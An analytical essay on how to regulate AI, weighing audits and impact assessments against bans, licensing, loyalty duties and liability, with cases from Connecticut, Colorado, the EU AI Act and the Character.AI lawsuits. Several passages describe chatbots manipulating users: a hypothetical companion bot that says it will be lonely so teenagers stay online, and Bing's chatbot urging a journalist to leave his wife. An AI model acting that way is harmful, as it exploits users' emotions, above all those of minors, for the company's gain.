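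Hartzog and colleagues also object that millions of separate choices may not produce a good outcome for society. They want lawmakers to protect people "regardless of what they choose". This goes too far if it means that consent never matters, since a person who understands a feature and can refuse it without penalty has a real choice. Their criticism applies best where refusing has serious consequences, as in hiring, or where the company benefits from people's confusion.

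Hartzog and colleagues praise a 2024 Minnesota bill that would let people contest the result of automated profiling when it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A right to challenge a decision is less of a burden on people than a right to consent, because they can object after a harm has happened instead of having to predict it.

### The hard case of Connecticut and Colorado

Many bills combine procedure with substance, which makes them harder to classify. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, which died in 2024, is the most instructive example because Hartzog and colleagues admire it. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those used for certain consequential decisions about people. Organizations that used such systems would have had a duty of care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had a narrower duty, limited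 to risks from the intended and contracted uses of their systems.

The bill also told companies how to show that they had taken care. An organization using a high-risk system had to:

- run a risk management program and carry out impact assessments;
- review the system every year for discrimination;
- tell consumers about the system and publish certain information about it;
- offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible.

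If it did these things, the law would presume that it had used reasonable care, but an opponent could rebut that presumption with evidence.

Hartzog and colleagues describe this presumption without criticizing it, although it seems to invite the box-checking they warn about elsewhere. How much it would have weakened the duty depends on how easily an opponent could rebut it. Under New York City's law, the employer using the hiring tool with a ratio of 0.6 publishes that number and keeps using the tool. Connecticut's bill would have put the same number in the employer's files through the annual review, strengthening the duty by creating evidence that the employer knew of the risk and did nothing. But if courts asked only whether the employer had completed its assessments, the employer could have used the same file in its defense. Anyone reading such a bill should check whether a bad result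 defeats the presumption, and whether the people who would challenge the company can obtain its records.

The duty was also narrow. A committee draft had given developers of generative AI one that extended to deceptive practices, emotional and physical injury, and intrusions on privacy. The version that passed the Senate covered only discrimination. A company could have met that duty with a system that manipulated or watched everyone equally, which is the gap Hartzog identifies in his second argument about bias.

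Colorado's legislature passed a substantially similar bill, SB 24-205, on May 8, 2024, and the governor signed it that month. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. Legislators in both states have continued to debate these rules, so the 2024 texts show how such laws work but are not a reliable guide to what either state requires today.

### The case for procedure

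Kaminski explains why so many regulators have chosen what she calls risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm across society before it happens. Lawsuits deal poorly with some of AI's harms. A system may affect many people slightly, its victims may be unable to trace the cause, and some of the damage may not have happened yet. Pollution raises the same difficulties, and AI regulators have borrowed the impact assessment partly from environmental law. It requires an organization to identify a system's risks, document them and often reduce them before release. In the better versions, the organization repeats the assessment as the system and its uses change, which allows for adjustments that a fixed list of banned products does not.

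Supporters also argue that assessments teach policymakers about a technology while the rules are still new. New York's audits did this despite their flaws. A legislator who wants to impose a minimum ratio of 0.8 now knows that about half of the published audits report a lower ratio for at least one group, and can see how unstable the ratio is for small groups. In the city's "culture fit" example, the ratio of 0.33 for Asian women comes from 12 applicants, and one more high scorer among them would have raised it to 0.44. Without this information, legislators might have set a minimum that punished employers for chance results.

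This argument is strongest for rules that set a level of performance. It is weaker when someone objects to a system's purpose, because a legislator who opposes the constant tracking of people in public can forbid it without knowing the error rate. Lawsuits, like audits, also provide information. Kaminski points out that they force companies to reveal facts that regulators have missed, so liability can inform later rules as well as punish past conduct.

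Kaminski also sharply criticizes the approach she describes. Regulators tend to deal with what they can measure, so an agency that assesses facial recognition is likely to reduce the technology's error rate and neglect the effect of pervasive surveillance. Regulators may also treat an unknown risk as zero. She cites officials who assumed that buried nuclear waste would stay where it was, but the rock turned out to have cracks that let water through. Above all, risk regulation usually starts from the assumption that society will use the technology and only has to fix it. She would keep assessments and add stronger tools, including bans on some systems and licenses that regulators can revoke.

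Hartzog and Kaminski therefore disagree less than the phrase "half-measure" suggests. Hartzog accepts that audits and assessments are necessary, and Kaminski accepts that they are not enough. Those who favor a lighter approach can still disagree with both of them about what should happen while regulators are learning. They would let companies use a system and correct it as problems appear, which makes sense when the harm is small and reversible. Hartzog would make companies justify a system before using it, which would delay some useful ones. In New York, employers could keep using their tools, at applicants' risk, while researchers spent more than a year collecting the audits.

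## Writing rules that constrain AI: bans, duties and liability

Hartzog wants lawmakers to decide whether to permit a system, who must show that it is safe, what its maker owes its users, and who pays when it does harm. To compare the rules he proposes, suppose a company plans a companion chatbot for teenagers that acts as a friend and remembers what users confide in it. In tests, users stay longer if the chatbot says it will be lonely when they leave, so the company keeps that feature.

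If the law required only disclosure, the company would tell users they are talking to a machine, publish a description of its tests, and release the chatbot with the lonely goodbye unchanged. That notice might help a teenager who had mistaken the chatbot for a person, but it would do little for one who is attached to the chatbot despite knowing it is a machine.

### Deciding whether to permit a system

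Hartzog and Evan Selinger argue that no one can ever deploy face surveillance safely. The technology gives power to the watcher by making people easier to watch, and Hartzog thinks the usual safeguards leave that power in place. Consent, for example, means little when people cannot walk down a street without showing their faces.

The argument depends on a further claim, that legal limits on use would not hold. Someone who expects the police to obey a warrant requirement can accept everything Hartzog says about power and still prefer warrants to a ban. Hartzog told the senators that there was "room for debate" on the point. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog was less cautious. He endorsed a list of bans from three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and wrote that "there is no world in which humanity will be better off"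 with the tools on it. The European Union's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, covers much of the same ground more narrowly:

| Use Hartzog would ban | What the EU's AI Act bans |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Its use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
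| Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places | Live use by police, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes |
| Social scoring | Scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers | Nothing specific; hiring software is "high-risk" and carries duties instead |

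Hartzog's wording would need work before it could become law. An employer could get around a ban on "fully automated" firing by having a manager click "approve" on every decision. In the testimony, he asked for a ban on "unconstrained" facial recognition, which implies that a constrained version would be acceptable, although he and Selinger think no version of face surveillance is safe.

Companies often object that lawmakers should regulate the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. Hartzog quotes an IBM executive, Christina Montgomery, who told Congress in 2023 that AI is "just a tool" and asked for "precision regulation" of specific uses. He replies that no technology is neutral, because every design choice makes some outcomes more likely than others. He is right about the chatbot, whose designers made it harder to leave before any teenager used it. But the bans in the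 table all apply to uses, so IBM's principle does not rule them out. The disagreement matters most for products like the chatbot, which can do harm even when people use them as intended.

Companion chatbots are not on Hartzog's list, so anyone drafting rules would have to consider them separately. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Hawley pressed Microsoft's Brad Smith to keep everyone under 18 off the company's Bing chatbot, then open to 13-year-olds (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Smith answered that he did not want to stop an eighth grader from using it to learn algebra. This is a good objection to banning all chatbots for minors, but a ban could cover products that simulate friendship or romance and still allow tutoring.

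Unlike the threshold question, the question of whether superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity is a "red herring", according to Hartzog and colleagues, who cite AI ethicists who say that it distracts from present harms. They also repeat Hartzog's view that if AI does cause existential harm, "industry will be the engine", with governments complicit or inattentive. Some in industry also dismiss the risk. Nvidia's William Dally told the same Senate hearing that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction".

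Many prominent AI scientists disagree with the "red herring" charge. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned that humanity could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They asked governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, to make developers show that their plans are safe, and to hold them liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. These proposals are close to Hartzog's own. His point about industry doesn't justify dismissing the risk either, since the scientists want to regulate the same companies. The charge is weak, and his case for bans and duties does not depend on it.

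### How bans have fared

Europe's recent experience suggests that bans can be quicker to apply than procedural rules. In July 2026 an amendment to the AI Act banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties rely on detailed technical standards, which were late. A ban on making fake nudes needs far less preparation, though this one is too new to have an enforcement record.

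The amendment also illustrates the main objection to bans, that they become outdated. The original Act did not name nudification apps, so legislators had to add them later. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that lawmakers who write a rule for a particular technology must settle its content in advance, when they know least. A general standard such as "reasonable care" lets courts decide later, based on the facts of each case. He would therefore rely mostly on the existing law of negligence, defective products, fraud and consumer protection.

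Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hackers and later extended to almost any computer connected to the internet. Because the Act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke an office computer policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021. The Act is good evidence that a technology law can outlive its purpose, but the trouble came from a broad, vague phrase. A narrow ban might have become obsolete, but it would not have put office workers at risk of prosecution. Dickinson's objection is therefore strongest against rules that name a technique, and weaker against a ban on a practice such as social scoring, which stays the same whatever software is used. Hartzog also wants Congress to narrow the Act, so that researchers can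 look for abuses in AI systems without fear of breaking it.

Police do not always obey bans on AI. San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin did the same in 2020. In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in both cities had got around the bans by asking neighboring police forces to run searches for them. The newspaper found at least five such requests from San Francisco, none of which produced a match, and at least 13 searches for Austin. San Francisco's police department acknowledged that the requests broke the city's rules, but it faced no penalty.

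New Orleans chose limits over a complete ban. A 2022 ordinance let police use facial recognition to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the *Post* reported that for about two years officers had received automatic alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned the faces of passersby. These are only three cities, and journalists can count only the searches they discover. Still, the known violations were much larger in New Orleans, which had allowed some use, and this modestly supports Hartzog's doubt that limits will hold. All three cases show that a ban should also cover searches that others run for the police, and that it needs a penalty.

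### Who has to prove safety

A company can usually sell a product first, and a regulator or an injured person must then show that something is wrong with it. Licensing reverses this burden by requiring the company to submit evidence before selling to a regulator, which can refuse permission, attach conditions or later revoke the license. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale call their version "unlawfulness by default". Under their proposal, some AI developers would have to demonstrate that their technology is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair, inaccurate or illegitimate in its legal basis and purpose. Hartzog compares this to how governments clear drugs and medical devices before sale.

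Hartzog and his colleagues waver on AI licensing. They want companies to test AI systems before release, but add in a footnote that this is "not necessarily an endorsement of an AI license system". A few pages later, they say licensing "could be a powerful correction" to harmful business models. On his own, Hartzog has supported licensing more consistently. He recommended it to the Senate and later called it one of the most significant steps lawmakers could take, while admitting that it has drawbacks.

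Microsoft also wanted licenses. Smith told the senators that a license was "indispensable" in some high-risk cases, though not sufficient, and compared it to a driver's license. He agreed with Hartzog that this was no time for half-measures. A proposal from industry is therefore not always self-regulation, because under licensing an outside body can refuse a company permission.

Microsoft may also have had less to fear from that outsider than its smaller rivals did. Dickinson argues that prior approval entrenches large companies, which can afford to comply and supply much of the expertise regulators depend on. He points to Mississippi, where Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, stopped operating after the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages. He adds that officials tend to be too cautious. The public blames the Food and Drug Administration when it approves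 a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who suffer when it delays a good one.

These are strong reasons against licensing AI in general. They also count against Hartzog's suggestion that companies should justify their systems "by proving they will not harm us", a standard that no useful product could meet. They are weaker reasons against licensing a few dangerous uses with a defined test. When Hawley brought up a conversation in which Bing's chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife, Smith replied that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day and that the technology "does require real users". Hawley said he did not want 13-year-olds to be Microsoft's "guinea pig". For the companion chatbot, a regulator could ask for trials with consenting adults and for the company's data on the lonely goodbye. That would delay the product by some months, which seems reasonable when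 the first users would otherwise be children.

### Loyalty and care

Once a product is on the market, Hartzog would have its maker owe users two duties that they cannot sign away. The duty of care requires the company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whether or not it gains from that harm. A chatbot's maker may have breached this duty if it fails to notice that a user is talking about suicide. The duty of loyalty forbids the company to profit at users' expense, even if it has been careful. A maker that uses loneliness to keep a teenager online until two in the morning has breached this duty, even if the feature works as designed.

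Hartzog would write loyalty into law in two steps. The first is a general ban. Hartzog and colleagues recommend the wording of a 2023 Senate bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would forbid a company to process personal data or design technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person", as regards that person's data or experience of the platform. Legislators and courts would then add specific rules where companies have the most to gain from disloyalty. Rules on health data, for example, would be strict about marketing and looser about medical research in the public interest. A rule for the chatbot might forbid simulated distress that discourages a minor from logging off.

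This design answers part of Dickinson's objection, because the general duty would still cover tricks that nobody foresaw, even though the specific rules may become outdated. But it is harder to predict what a general duty requires. A company could argue that its chatbot serves lonely teenagers' best interests by keeping them company, and nobody would know whether it was right until a court ruled. American courts often dismiss privacy cases because the plaintiff cannot show a concrete injury. Hartzog and colleagues also expect a duty of loyalty to help people who sue, arguing that exploiting a relationship of trust can itself count as a concrete injury.

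Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known criticism of such duties in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), a response to the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who had proposed that online companies owe users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Khan and Pozen pointed out that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. They argued that if the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, its directors cannot faithfully serve both shareholders and users.

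This objection has a legal answer. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statute that forbids disloyal design would limit what they may do for shareholders, just as a pollution law does. But the incentive problem remains, because executives under pressure to increase revenue will interpret "best interests" as favorably to the company as they can. The duty therefore needs the specific rules of the second step and someone outside the company to enforce them.

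Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea would make people complacent about the power of the largest platforms and distract from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up. This is Hartzog's legitimation claim applied to one of his own favorite remedies. It has the same weakness, since nobody has shown that interest in loyalty duties displaced an antitrust case. As FTC chair in 2022, Khan cited Hartzog and Richards in a speech calling for substantive limits on the use of data.

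### Who pays for harm

Hartzog wants companies to be liable for how they design AI systems as well as for what they say about them. Under the law of defective products, an injured person can often win by showing that a safer design was reasonably available. Parents who sued over the companion chatbot could offer, as the safer design, the same chatbot without the lonely goodbye.

Hartzog would also hold companies liable for supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of someone else's deception, a theory the FTC already uses. He quotes Khan's example of a developer who knew, or should have known, that scammers would use its software to fake videos of tax officials. The theory has limits, as the FTC found when it sued the data broker Kochava for selling precise location data. The agency argued that buyers could follow people to sensitive places and harm them. In 2023 a judge found this plausible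 but ruled that the FTC had not alleged that such harm was happening or likely, so the agency had to rewrite its complaint before the case could go forward.

Regulators cannot pursue every case, so Hartzog and colleagues want a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for an agency. They also want to hold executives personally accountable, and cite an FTC order that placed continuing obligations on James Cory Rellas, chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, after a data security failure.

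Dickinson agrees with much of this, because it relies on general law and acts after harm occurs. He admits that blame can be hard to assign when nobody can explain what a neural network did, but points out that courts have dealt with similar problems. They can presume negligence when that kind of accident rarely happens without it, or hold a manufacturer liable without proof of fault. He and Hartzog disagree mainly about whether liability is enough by itself.

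The lawsuits against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company whose users included many teenagers, are a good test of that question. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was defectively designed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

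The suits probably helped change the product. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, a much bigger change than a warning label. But the company also faced pressure from Congress, where Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors.

Liability also fell well short. It came after children had died, and because the families settled, no jury decided whether the design was defective and other companies got no clear rule to follow. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a winning bid of just over $32 million for its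 platform. A bankrupt company may be unable to pay people it has harmed, and the threat of damages does little to deter founders who expect to run out of money first. A drafter who relies on lawsuits should consider requiring companies to carry insurance before they release such a product, as most states require of drivers.
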